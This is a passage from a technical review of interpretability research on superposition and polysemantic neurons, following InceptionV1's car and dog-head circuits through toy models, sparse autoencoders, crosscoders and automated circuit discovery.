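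Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) revised the account of correlated features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text instead of artificial features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so the features had the correlations of real language. They found that interference between related words can help the network reconstruct them. Words related to the Beatles are too rare to get dimensions nearly to themselves, and the network reconstructed them very poorly when each was the only word in the input. But in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles", it reconstructed the word better than it did from the word alone, because related words added to the signal. The ReLU and a negative constant suppressed most false alarms when the related words appeared without "Beatles".

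When correlated features overlap like this, a decoder may not need a ReLU, and Prieto and colleagues call that case linear superposition. The twelve months formed a ring, and a purely linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others needed a non-linear decoder. Opposite pairs, a common arrangement in the 2022 paper, also depended on the number of dimensions. With twelve artificial features correlated in a ring, the pairs appeared when the network had between six and ten dimensions, and with fewer dimensions the features stayed in a ring.

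For InceptionV1, this suggests that overlap between a snout and an ear might be useful, because each is evidence for the other. Cars and dogs do not support each other in this way, so their overlap is still the kind that a later layer has to filter out. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) draws a similar distinction between structural interference, which reflects real relations in the data, and incidental interference. (Incidental polysemanticity, from the previous section, is a different idea: it concerns the luck of the initial weights.)

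Correlations also affect whether the same features end up together in every network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trains ten small networks for each of several settings with more classes than dimensions, and compares the angles between class directions in every pair of networks. With 90 classes and 30 dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' angles was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.80 for a type of correlation labelled "global".

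This matters for the proposal to retrain InceptionV1 and see whether it spreads the car feature over dog neurons again. The networks with uncorrelated features had too few dimensions, but the arrangement of their features was largely arbitrary. So if a retrained InceptionV1 spread its car feature over bird neurons instead, a shortage of neurons could still be the cause.

### From storage to computation

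*Zoom In* describes superposition as a way for the network to store a feature and retrieve it later. *Toy Models of Superposition* also examines whether a network can compute with features while they overlap.

It makes little sense to ask whether a "neuron" is polysemantic in the network described so far, because its middle layer has no ReLU. Rotating all the directions in $h$ leaves the outputs unchanged, so no single coordinate of $h$ has a particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron was pure when features were present at least half the time. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share neurons. Below about 4 per cent, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. However, copying an input does not require a ReLU in the middle, and the network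 tended not to use it where possible.

They then chose a task for which the network does need it. Each feature is now either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, and the network has to output its absolute value:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h + b), \qquad \text{target } y_i = |x_i|$$

With three features and six neurons, training gave each feature one neuron for its positive side and one for its negative side, and the output added the two. The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, which is enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Importance fell by a fifth from each feature to the next.

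| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | All pure |
| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number highly polysemantic, for features of low importance |
| 0.01 and 0.003 | More of them, with more features each |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

In the middle of this range, a network has both pure and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does. Many neurons have a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others, so the main feature causes nearly all of their strongest activations, while their weaker activations come from a mix of features.

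The paper does not mention unions over cases, but the function it chose is one. In

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

each neuron detects one of two mirrored cases and the output accepts either, just as the complex Gabor neurons in conv2d1 respond to an edge whichever side is dark. The experiment therefore puts one of the 2020 motifs inside the other. When features are rare, the network carries out many unions at once on neurons that they share, and a single neuron can detect the positive case of one feature and the negative case of an unrelated one. An equivalent in InceptionV1 would be a neuron that responds to left-facing dog heads and right-facing lorries, with each half joined to its mirror image in the next layer.

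This is harder than storing features, because a union over mirrored cases depends on its ReLUs. The network has to apply them to mixtures of features and still get approximately the right answer for each. Elhage and colleagues take the result as support for the broader hypothesis that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) later derived lower bounds on the neurons and parameters a network needs to compute a given number of features in parallel. These bounds apply to computing the features, which an argument about how many directions fit into a space does not cover.

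### A neuron with a main job and a side job

In one trained network, Elhage and colleagues worked out how an absolute value survives the sharing. They found two instances of a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. One neuron has a weight of 2 from feature $a$ and $-\tfrac12$ from feature $b$, so it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(2a - \tfrac12 b\right),$$

and it feeds the outputs for $|a|$ and $|b|$ with weights of $\tfrac12$ and 2. Each route multiplies to a strength of 1, so the neuron gives the right value for positive $a$ and for negative $b$. The errors are very unequal, however.

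| Design | Outputs for $a = 1$ alone (should be 1 and 0) | Outputs for $b = -1$ alone (should be 0 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: in $[1, -1]$, out $[1, 1]$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Unequal weights: in $[2, -\tfrac12]$, out $[\tfrac12, 2]$ | 1 and 4 | 0.25 and 1 |
| Unequal weights plus inhibition | 1 and 0 | 0.25 and 1 |

Unequal weights reduce one error from 1 to 0.25 but increase the other from 1 to 4. This pays off only with the inhibition in the last row, where a second neuron responds to positive $a$ and has a strong negative weight to the output for $b$. With a weight of −5, the false signal of 4 becomes −1, and the output ReLU turns it into 0. The price is that when $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ occur together, the network misses $b$ entirely, but this seldom happens if both are rare. (A neuron that did nothing except inhibit would save nothing, because the network could have given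 it to $b$. Presumably it has other work as well.)

A neuron that is mainly for dogs and slightly for cars would look much like this. Both weights would be positive, since neither a dog nor a car detector has negative activations, but the errors are the same:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(2\,\text{dog} + \tfrac12\,\text{car}\right)$$

A later dog neuron that multiplies this activation by $\tfrac12$ gets a small false signal of 0.25 from a car, which a threshold can remove. A later car neuron that multiplies it by 2 gets a false signal of 4 from a dog. This fits the statement in *Zoom In* that the network can accurately retrieve the dog, and it explains why recovering the car is harder. The problem grows as the neuron responds more unequally to dogs and cars. If a car activates it only 5 per cent as strongly as a dog, a later neuron scaled to get a signal of 1 from a car would get a false signal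 of 20 from a dog. Spreading the car over several neurons helps, as it did in the four-neuron code.

If mixed4e recovers the car in this way, the real weights to its car neurons should be positive from the dog neurons that carry the car signal and negative from other dog neurons. The negative weights would cancel the false alarms.

### How many features fit?

The footnote in *Zoom In* is right about the number of almost orthogonal directions. But a network also has to recover the features, and that depends on how many of them are present at once. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, has a lower bound for this. To recover any combination of at most $s$ features out of $n$, the number of dimensions must be at least

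$$m \ge C\, s \log\frac{n}{s}$$

for some constant $C$. An appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that a bound of this form applies to the toy network if it recovers every such input accurately and $W$ roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

If $s$ stays fixed, the bound allows $n$ to grow exponentially with $m$. In the toy model, however, each feature is present with probability $p$, so about $s = pn$ are present at once and adding features also adds interference. Substituting this gives

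$$m \ge C\, n\, p \log\frac{1}{p},$$

and for a fixed $p$ the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The experiments agree, since doubling the dimensions simply doubled the number of features the network learned. The ratio can still be large. With $C$ set to 1 to show the scale, the bound allows about 4 features per dimension at $p = 0.1$, 22 at $p = 0.01$ and 145 at $p = 0.001$.

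Which version applies to InceptionV1 depends on whether the number of features present at one position grows as the network learns more features. A network that can recognise twice as many kinds of object is not given photographs with twice as many objects in them. If the additional features are rarer, so that the number present at one position stays about the same, the fixed-$s$ version is more appropriate, and the exponential is still possible in principle. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) makes an assumption of this kind by limiting the number of features present in any input to $s$. The toy model therefore does not refute the footnote's claim, but it shows that counting directions is not enough to establish it.

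### Claim by claim

| *Zoom In* (2020) | Later theory | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A feature can spread over neurons that do other things | Small networks learn to do this | Anticipated, and since demonstrated |
| Spreading saves neurons for more important tasks | Importance and sparsity determine each feature's share of a dimension | Anticipated, and made exact |
| Features that share must not occur together | Rarity is enough, though mutual exclusion makes sharing cheaper | Corrected |
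| Exponentially many directions are almost orthogonal | At a fixed sparsity, the number of features grows linearly with dimensions | True, but a poor guide to capacity |
| The network stores a feature and retrieves it later | It can also compute with overlapping features | New |
| A pure neuron comes first and the mixing follows | Not part of the definition | Dropped |
| Unfold the network, or train one without polysemantic neurons | Both routes, and combinations of them | Anticipated |

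The dropped claim was the most distinctive part of the original observation. In 2020, "superposition" meant something a circuit does between two layers, turning a clean car detector in one layer into part of a mixture in the next. In the 2022 paper, it describes a single layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. This definition is more general because it also covers layers whose features were never separate, but it leaves out the argument that the network was able to keep cars apart from dogs. The toy network cannot test that argument, because its inputs are pure features by construction.

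One of the two remedies, training a network without superposition, is easy on a small scale. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that penalizing the activity of the middle layer prevents superposition but makes the errors larger. It predicts a large loss of performance in real networks, where many useful features are rare. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer were more hopeful in a comment on the paper. They had made toy networks whose neurons were all pure by changing the training and the initial weights, and in some conditions they found no loss of performance.

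"Unfolding" became the definite mathematical problem of finding, from a layer's activations, a larger set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Arora and colleagues had already solved this problem approximately for word embeddings. It is still hard because nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and the search is enormous for a large network. In another comment, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to find such directions, recovered the features of an artificial dataset almost exactly, but that their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

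## What have newer methods found in the same network?

The sparse autoencoder soon became the usual way to "unfold" a layer into pure features. Researchers developed it mainly on language models and began applying it to InceptionV1 in 2024. They have used it to find curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family, as well as left-facing and right-facing animal features in the same layers as the dog-head circuit. They have studied the car signal in mixed4d much less.

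### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one position of one layer. In mixed4b this is a list $x$ of 512 numbers. The autoencoder has its own set of features, usually several times as many as the layer has neurons, and first calculates how active each one is:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

It then rebuilds the original list as a sum of directions, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$:

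$$x' = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to make the following as small as possible, on average over many positions:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

This is the standard objective, as given in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the penalty makes features compete, because an active feature has to reduce the error by enough to offset the penalty it adds.

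The autoencoder needs the penalty because, with more directions than neurons, it can rebuild the same activations in many ways. The invented code from earlier, with four dog features and a car in four neurons, shows how the penalty determines which way the autoencoder uses. Suppose the autoencoder has already learned the five correct directions.

| Activations | Using dog features only | Total activity | Using the car direction | Total activity |
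|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Half of each dog feature | 2 | One car | 1 |
| (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 of dog 1, half of the others | 3 | One car and dog 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Dogs 1 and 2 | 2 | Impossible without negative activity | – |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | All four dog features | 4 | A car at double strength | 2 |

In the first three rows, the description with the lowest penalty is the right one. In the fourth, the car also has a lower penalty, so the penalty would favour a car even if the photograph showed a dog with all four parts.

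The encoder is also limited by having only one layer. For a car, its sum is half the total of the four weights, plus the constant. The average sum over the six possible pairs of dog features is exactly the same, whatever the weights are. So if the encoder detects the car at all, at least one pair of dog features produces a car reading that is at least as strong. This problem is less serious when a feature covers more neurons than in this tiny code, but it means that a sparse autoencoder can have the right directions and still wrongly indicate when a feature is present.

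The penalty also makes activations too small. If a single feature has true strength $a$, minimizing $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder underestimates every active feature by the same amount and sets the weakest ones to zero.

### Missing curve detectors and a double curve

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders on the five early layers from conv2d0 to mixed3b. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had neurons. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training picture and trained until the autoencoder had processed about 5 billion activations. Most positions show background and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations.

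Gorton also checked that the network matched the one studied in the Circuits thread. The widely used PyTorch version had a slightly different normalization layer, which changed the network's behaviour significantly, so Gorton corrected it first.

Gorton repeated the older test with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched the known curve-detector neurons. Others responded to intermediate orientations that no neuron strongly preferred. The equivariant family of curve detectors, which looked incomplete in individual neurons, therefore also includes features represented by combinations of neurons.

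The autoencoder also split several neurons into simpler features. It split neuron 44 of conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorize, into brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor features. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, both with the same orientation.

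The most striking case is neuron 359 of mixed3b, a "double curve" detector that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third was another double-curve detector.

Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a larger $\lambda$. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This is probably because one curve detector is enough to describe a patch with one curve, and a high penalty discourages a second active feature for the same patch. The trend supports Gorton's suspicion, but it is based on only three autoencoders, and the paper does not show that the double-curve feature disappears entirely.

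Gorton presents all of these as examples from a very early report, without a systematic count. The paper shows pictures sampled from ten levels of activation, from zero to the maximum. This matters for claims about pure features because weak responses to other things would also be visible.

### Families of rotated and mirrored features

After an autoencoder finds a few hundred features, someone still has to work out which are rotated or mirrored copies of each other. Gorton (2024) built this step into the training in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. A group crosscoder receives the activations for one image and is trained to predict the activations for that image and every rotated and flipped version of it.

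The simplest case has two versions, the photograph and its mirror image. Each feature has a direction with two blocks, $d_i = [d_i^{\text{original}},\ d_i^{\text{flipped}}]$. For a feature that detects left-facing dog heads, the first block would consist mostly of the left-facing neuron and the second mostly of the right-facing neuron, because the flipped photograph activates that one. For a feature that detects heads in either pose, the two blocks would be the same. Comparing the blocks would therefore show directly whether a feature is equivariant or invariant.

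Gorton used 32 versions, made up of 16 rotations and their reflections, and applied the method to mixed3b. The objective is nearly the same as before:

$$\sum_{g} \lVert x_g - x'_g \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

Here $x_g$ contains the activations for version $g$ at the point corresponding to the original position. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ prevents the crosscoder from reducing the penalty by halving an activation and doubling $d_i$, which would leave the result unchanged.

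Gorton compared two features by shifting the blocks of one through all 32 transformations and recording the greatest similarity to the other, so two curve detectors at different orientations counted as nearly identical. When Gorton mapped the features by this measure, they formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had identified by hand, such as curves. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same layer formed much less distinct families. The blocks also showed each feature's symmetry. A curve detector's blocks matched again only after a full turn, while a line detector's matched after half a turn, since a line looks the same upside down.

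Gorton's paper covers only mixed3b. The next step for the union motif would be to apply the two-version crosscoder to mixed4b and mixed4c. If the 2020 account is correct, mixed4b should contain many features whose blocks differ, and mixed4c should contain dog-head features whose blocks agree.

A different approach keeps the number of directions small. With an ordinary autoencoder, the sparsest solution has a separate feature for every orientation of everything. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead trained an autoencoder to give the same answer for an image and all its rotations, and separately learned a matrix $M$ that turns the activations for one orientation into those for the next. If $\psi(x)$ stands for the activations caused by image $x$, and $g$ for a quarter turn, the aim is

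$$\psi(g^p x) \approx M^p\, \psi(x).$$

Erdogan and Lucic tested this on small networks trained on artificial pictures of four shapes, not on InceptionV1. The matrix explained 98.7 per cent of the variance in the rotated activations. Assuming that rotation changed nothing explained 5 per cent in a convolutional network and 49 per cent in one without convolutions. They then used the autoencoder's output to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether a certain shape appeared in a certain orientation. Their autoencoder generally did better than ordinary ones, including one with four times as many features, but was worse at reconstructing activations with few active features.

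For the dog heads, the useful part would be $M$, which for left-right flips should approximately swap the left-facing and right-facing neurons and leave the final dog-head neuron unchanged. The invariant autoencoder would be a poor test of the union, because its training merges the two poses whether or not InceptionV1 does.

### Separate curve detectors, or one curve?

If an autoencoder finds curve detectors between the known ones, there may be others between those. Orientation is continuous, so there is no single correct number of detectors.

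In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) start from this possibility. Their block-sparse featurizers group directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks rather than the number of active individual directions. Within an active block, the activations can take any combination of values, including negative ones, so a block can represent a continuous family, which they call a manifold.

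They first tested the method on artificial activations, built by adding up points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. The three versions of their method recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, close to the possible maximum of 99 per cent. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent, because it broke each shape into fragments.

Fel, Kowal and Byun found that the curve-detector neurons in InceptionV1 all read from a single continuous manifold (*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*). They describe both the neurons and Gorton's features as a fragmented view of this manifold.

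A simple example shows how many detectors can share one block. Suppose two numbers represent a curve's orientation $\theta$ as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A detector that prefers orientation $\theta_i$ can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos\theta\cos\theta_i + \sin\theta\sin\theta_i - c\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta - \theta_i) - c\big).$$

With $c = 0.8$, the detector responds to curves within about 37 degrees of its preferred orientation. Since $\theta_i$ can take any value, two dimensions are enough for any number of curve detectors. A "missing" detector is a value of $\theta_i$ that no neuron uses.

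Fel and colleagues found that the real block also contains higher harmonics, which change faster than these two numbers as the curve turns. The second harmonic, for instance, peaks at both 0 and 180 degrees. They think it explains a 2020 observation that the responses of some families of neurons repeat after half a turn.

In this picture, the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ moves round a circle as $\theta$ changes, so its position in the block is equivariant, while its distance from the centre stays at 1 and is therefore invariant. Summing many evenly spaced curve detectors gives nearly the same invariant quantity, so a union over a whole family can measure how active a block is, regardless of where in the block the activity lies.

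Whether dog heads work like this is an open question. Left and right are separate cases in the 2020 diagram, but a real head can turn to any angle between them. The oriented neurons may correspond to two points on a continuous range of poses. Fel and colleagues report nothing on the dog-head neurons.

### Features that cross branches

Gorton's first autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b each covered a single branch, on the assumption that a feature would use the branch with the most suitable filter size. An appendix to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* tests this assumption by training an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, and shows that it was largely wrong. Even the features most specific to the 5×5 branch had only about 80 per cent of their positive weight there, while some features had almost none there and many fell in between.

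Early results for mixed4e looked similar. In mixed5b, only a small fraction of features concentrated on the 5×5 branch, and most spread more widely. An autoencoder trained on one branch will therefore miss any feature that is recognizable only from several branches together. Gorton's curve features are still valid, but the branch-specific autoencoders may have missed others.

The spread across branches also somewhat complicates one explanation for why the car signal mixes with dogs, which is that a narrow bottleneck forces them together. The dog neurons in the 2020 diagram are on two branches, each with its own bottleneck, so compression would have to cause the same mixture twice. This is possible, since dogs are so common in the network.

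Gorton covered mixed5b in a separate 2024 blog post, *Interpretable features and circuits in InceptionV1's mixed5b*. According to Bozoukov's summary, the autoencoder found interpretable features behind the layer's polysemantic neurons, as well as a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. The optimized images for these neurons had looked like nonsensical collages in 2017, so the result suggests that the layer seemed incoherent at least partly because researchers were looking at one neuron at a time.

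### Left-facing and right-facing animals again

Bozoukov covers the layers between, mixed4a to mixed4e, and comes closer than anyone else to retesting the dog-head circuit with features instead of neurons.

In these layers an ordinary autoencoder tends to waste many of its features, which never become active. Bozoukov used a k-sparse autoencoder, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad x' = W_d\, z + b_d$$

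TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Bozoukov chose $k = 32$ for every layer and used 16 times as many features as neurons, which gives 8,192 features for the 512 neurons of mixed4b. At most 0.4 per cent of them are active at any position. There is no penalty that would shrink the activations. To prevent unused features, Bozoukov also made $W_d$ the transpose of $W_e$, so the autoencoder reads and writes each feature along the same direction.

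Each autoencoder trained on about a billion lists of activations, taken from the ten most active positions in each picture. They all covered the whole layer, unlike Gorton's trial in mixed3b and mixed3a.

The features on the 5×5 branch of mixed4b were mainly about the pose or position of animals. In Bozoukov's circuit, one feature for animals facing left and one for animals facing right both feed a feature in mixed4c that detects animal faces. The face feature feeds three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs.

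The first step matches the 2020 circuit well. It joins left and right between the same two layers and involves the same branch. Bozoukov's method also had no built-in preference for dog heads or mirrored pairs. Two different ways of dividing up the network lead to the same pattern, so the union is less likely to be an artefact of choosing convenient neurons.

But it is one example, and its labels are uncertain. Bozoukov's diagram labels the mixed4c feature as detecting animal faces, while the text describes it as detecting animals near the bottom of the image. The text also groups features for left-facing animals with features for animals on the left side of the image. Flipping a photograph changes both the animal's direction and its position, but moving a left-facing animal across the image without flipping it would show which one a feature detects.

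The links between features are also less specific than weights. Bozoukov describes two ways of finding them. The first uses the formula $n_1 W n_2^{\top}$ from *Zoom In*. The second sets the list of activations most closely related to a feature to zero, finds the list in the next layer that changes most, and picks the feature whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to that list. Up to 32 features can be active at the chosen position, and zeroing the list removes all of them, so a strong effect in the next layer could come from a feature other than the one being studied, such as fur or eyes. An effect found this way also doesn't show whether the two poses inhibit each other or whether their weights are mirror images, which were the most distinctive parts of the original circuit.

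Even the claim that the mixed4c feature belongs to the 5×5 branch depends on how one measures it. Bozoukov reports that the branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, accounts for about 40 per cent of the feature's "total norm", or length, but does not specify whether this is a ratio of lengths or of squared lengths. If the lengths are squared, the branch's share of a feature spread evenly over the layer would be 12.5 per cent, so 40 per cent is a strong concentration. With plain lengths, the share for an even feature would already be $\sqrt{64/512}$, or about 35 per cent, and 40 per cent is only slightly above that.

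The later layers fit a progression from features for pose to features for kind, including ones for particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. Bozoukov gives examples of this general trend, not a full catalogue.

### Finding the car circuit automatically

Autoencoders change the units of a circuit. Other researchers kept the neurons and automated the search for connections between them.

Rajaram and colleagues score each connection by how much the earlier neuron affects the later one on a chosen set of pictures. The score is the earlier neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient, which is how much the later neuron's activity would change if the earlier one changed slightly. A connection from an inactive neuron therefore scores zero, even if its weight is large. The method starts with the highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then goes back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons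 until each layer has the set most strongly connected to the neighbouring layers.

For the car circuit, they used 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and kept five neurons in each of the layers mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. This search recovered the known car neurons and found the additional ones mentioned earlier. They then replaced the activations along the circuit's paths with those from a photograph of bananas. This changed the network's output for sports cars more than doing the same to circuits chosen by weight size, by influence on the car classes, or at random.

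These results strengthen the evidence for the upstream half of the car detector's circuit, because they show that the neurons affect the network's answers as well as having suitable weights. They provide less evidence about the dog neurons. A search that uses only pictures of cars, and keeps five of mixed4d's 528 neurons, will favour the neurons that respond most to cars. It would leave out a dog neuron that carried a small part of the car signal, even if dozens of such neurons together carried a large part of it.

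Rajaram and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on a version of InceptionV1 that they retrained on pairs of objects, such as a tabby cat beside a joystick. They searched the network's last three layers for the neurons responsible for each object, then cut the connections between the first two layers of the resulting circuit. Accuracy fell sharply for pairs that contained the object and rose slightly for the others. When they cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it became about equally likely to choose any class that included a loafer. Cutting circuits made of neurons chosen by the size of their weights, the nearest automatic equivalent of the 2020 method, had a negligible effect.

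That last comparison gives some reason to doubt circuits drawn from weights alone, but it is somewhat unfair to the original method. Olah and colleagues started from a neuron they had already identified and followed its largest weights, whereas the automatic version simply took the neurons with the largest weights in each layer. Cutting the connections of neurons that served several objects should also have done some damage on other pairs, yet there was a slight gain. However, the retrained network had only ten kinds of object to learn, so it had little need to share neurons among them.

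Rajaram and colleagues also used this search to correct errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can misidentify an object when the picture contains a misleading written label. The researchers found and removed the circuit that reads text in pictures of traffic lights. Cutting 6 per cent of the connections in one layer raised accuracy on pictures with misleading labels from 3 to 87 per cent.

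One circuit for all the cars in a set of pictures is rather coarse. In 2025, Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits*, proposed a method that finds many small circuits for a single picture, such as one each for the sky, the flags and the clock in a picture of a scoreboard. They start from neurons whose activation for the picture is in the top 1 per cent, and add a connection to the next layer if it passes two tests. First, setting the earlier neuron to zero must clearly reduce the later neuron's activation. Second, the two neurons must share enough of the pictures that activate them most:

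$$S = \frac{|\text{top pictures of both neurons}|}{|\text{top pictures of the earlier neuron}|}$$

They tested five networks, including ResNet-50 but not InceptionV1. Removing the circuits' neurons from ResNet-50 lowered the average score for the class from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing equally many neurons outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1, and removing random neurons lowered it to 15.7. In a study with 33 people, over 90 per cent found the connections appropriate.

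Applied to InceptionV1, these two tests would probably miss much of what Olah and colleagues described. The first ignores any case where the earlier neuron lowers the later one's activation, so it cannot show the mutual inhibition between left-facing and right-facing heads. The second would reject the connection from the car detector to a dog neuron, because the car detector's top pictures include cars and the dog neuron's are mostly dogs. It also gives unions low scores. If a neuron responds equally to two poses and all the lists have the same length, only about half of its top pictures can match those of either input, so $S$ is at most about ½. With ten cases, it would be at most about a tenth. The filter is useful for finding circuits that people can readily interpret, but it relies on the assumption that connected neurons have similar meanings, and the car circuit attracted attention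 because it connects neurons with different meanings.

### Has anyone recovered the car from the dog neurons?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have decomposed the dog neurons of mixed4d and recovered a car feature. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) reports a comparable result for a direction linked to the police van class, which responded to several unrelated things. The pictures that activated it fell into two clusters, and giving each cluster its own direction separated them.

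Bozoukov trained an autoencoder with about 8,400 features on all of mixed4d, so much of what the car test needs already exists. One could run photographs of cars through it and look for a feature that responds to them and whose direction includes neurons 241, 277 and 417, the dog neurons in the 2020 diagram. The direction should also resemble the outgoing weights of the mixed4c car detector. Bozoukov mentions no such feature, but the paper gives only selected examples and concentrates on animals, so the omission is weak evidence that the feature doesn't exist.

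A null result would also be hard to interpret. If cars activate the dog neurons only weakly, the car feature may often fall outside the 32 features that the autoencoder keeps at each position. Training on the most active positions could make this worse by leaving out positions where the car signal is faint.

A positive result would show how the car signal divides between the dog neurons and the additional car neurons that Rajaram and colleagues found. If nearly all of the car direction lay on a few car neurons, mixed4d would have a fairly ordinary car detector, and the dog neurons would carry only a small part of the signal. If most of it lay on dog neurons, researchers could subtract the direction from the layer's activations and measure the effect on the car classes and on the car neurons of mixed4e, while checking that dog recognition was unaffected. That would test the retrieval step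 that the 2020 essay left out.

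## How can a union be told apart from a superposition?

The dog-head neurons in mixed4c and the dog neurons in mixed4d that also respond to cars both have positive weights from several detectors whose subjects rarely appear at the same place in a photograph. These subjects include heads facing left and right for the first group, and dogs and cars for the second. Without the detectors' labels, someone looking at these weights could not tell which neurons were unions and which were superpositions.

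The glossary of *Zoom In* separates unions from superposition by meaning, counting a multifaceted neuron as polysemantic only if its cases are unrelated. Olah and colleagues define a pure neuron as one that responds to a single latent variable (an underlying property of the picture). The dog-head neuron is therefore pure if "dog head" counts as one property, but multifaceted if each pose counts separately.

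Meaning is one of at least four criteria that researchers could use:

- meaning: whether the cases have something in common;
- use: whether later neurons treat the cases alike or separate them again;
- recovery: whether the rest of the layer contains enough information to work out which case is present;
- wholeness: whether the neuron's response remains a single feature when a sparse autoencoder decomposes the layer more finely.

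### Do the cases share a meaning?

Whether two things are related is a human judgement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that the concepts sharing a neuron "appear unrelated from a human perspective", and that a network's concepts may have no natural description in words.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example in which the judgement goes wrong. A small network learns to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. It can do this with the identity

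$$xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big],$$

using a few ReLU neurons to approximate each square. A neuron that is active when $x+y$ is large responds to a large $x$ or a large $y$. A researcher who varied one input at a time would see two unrelated causes, but the network uses their sum as a single quantity. There is no superposition here, since the problem has only two dimensions.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made the comparison of cases more systematic by describing each neuron with a formula built from AND, OR and NOT. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using photographs with labels for 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. For each of the layer's 512 neurons, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then searched for the formula whose regions matched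 best, as measured by

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

The search adds one concept at a time and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. For one neuron, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average score over all neurons from 0.059 to 0.099.

Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by hand:

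| What the formula describes | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things related in both meaning and appearance | 50 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

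In this sample, related disjunctions are about twice as common as unrelated ones. But the 28 neurons in the second row show that the results depend heavily on the vocabulary. The neuron for cradles, buses and fire escapes detects vertical rails, and its formula needs an OR only because the photographs have no label for rails. Conversely, the formula for InceptionV1's dog-head neuron would probably contain no OR, and so would not reveal the union, because the label "dog" covers both poses.

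The scores are also low. An IoU of 0.099 means that the formula and the neuron overlap on only about a tenth of the area that either covers, so the formula leaves much of the neuron's behaviour unexplained.

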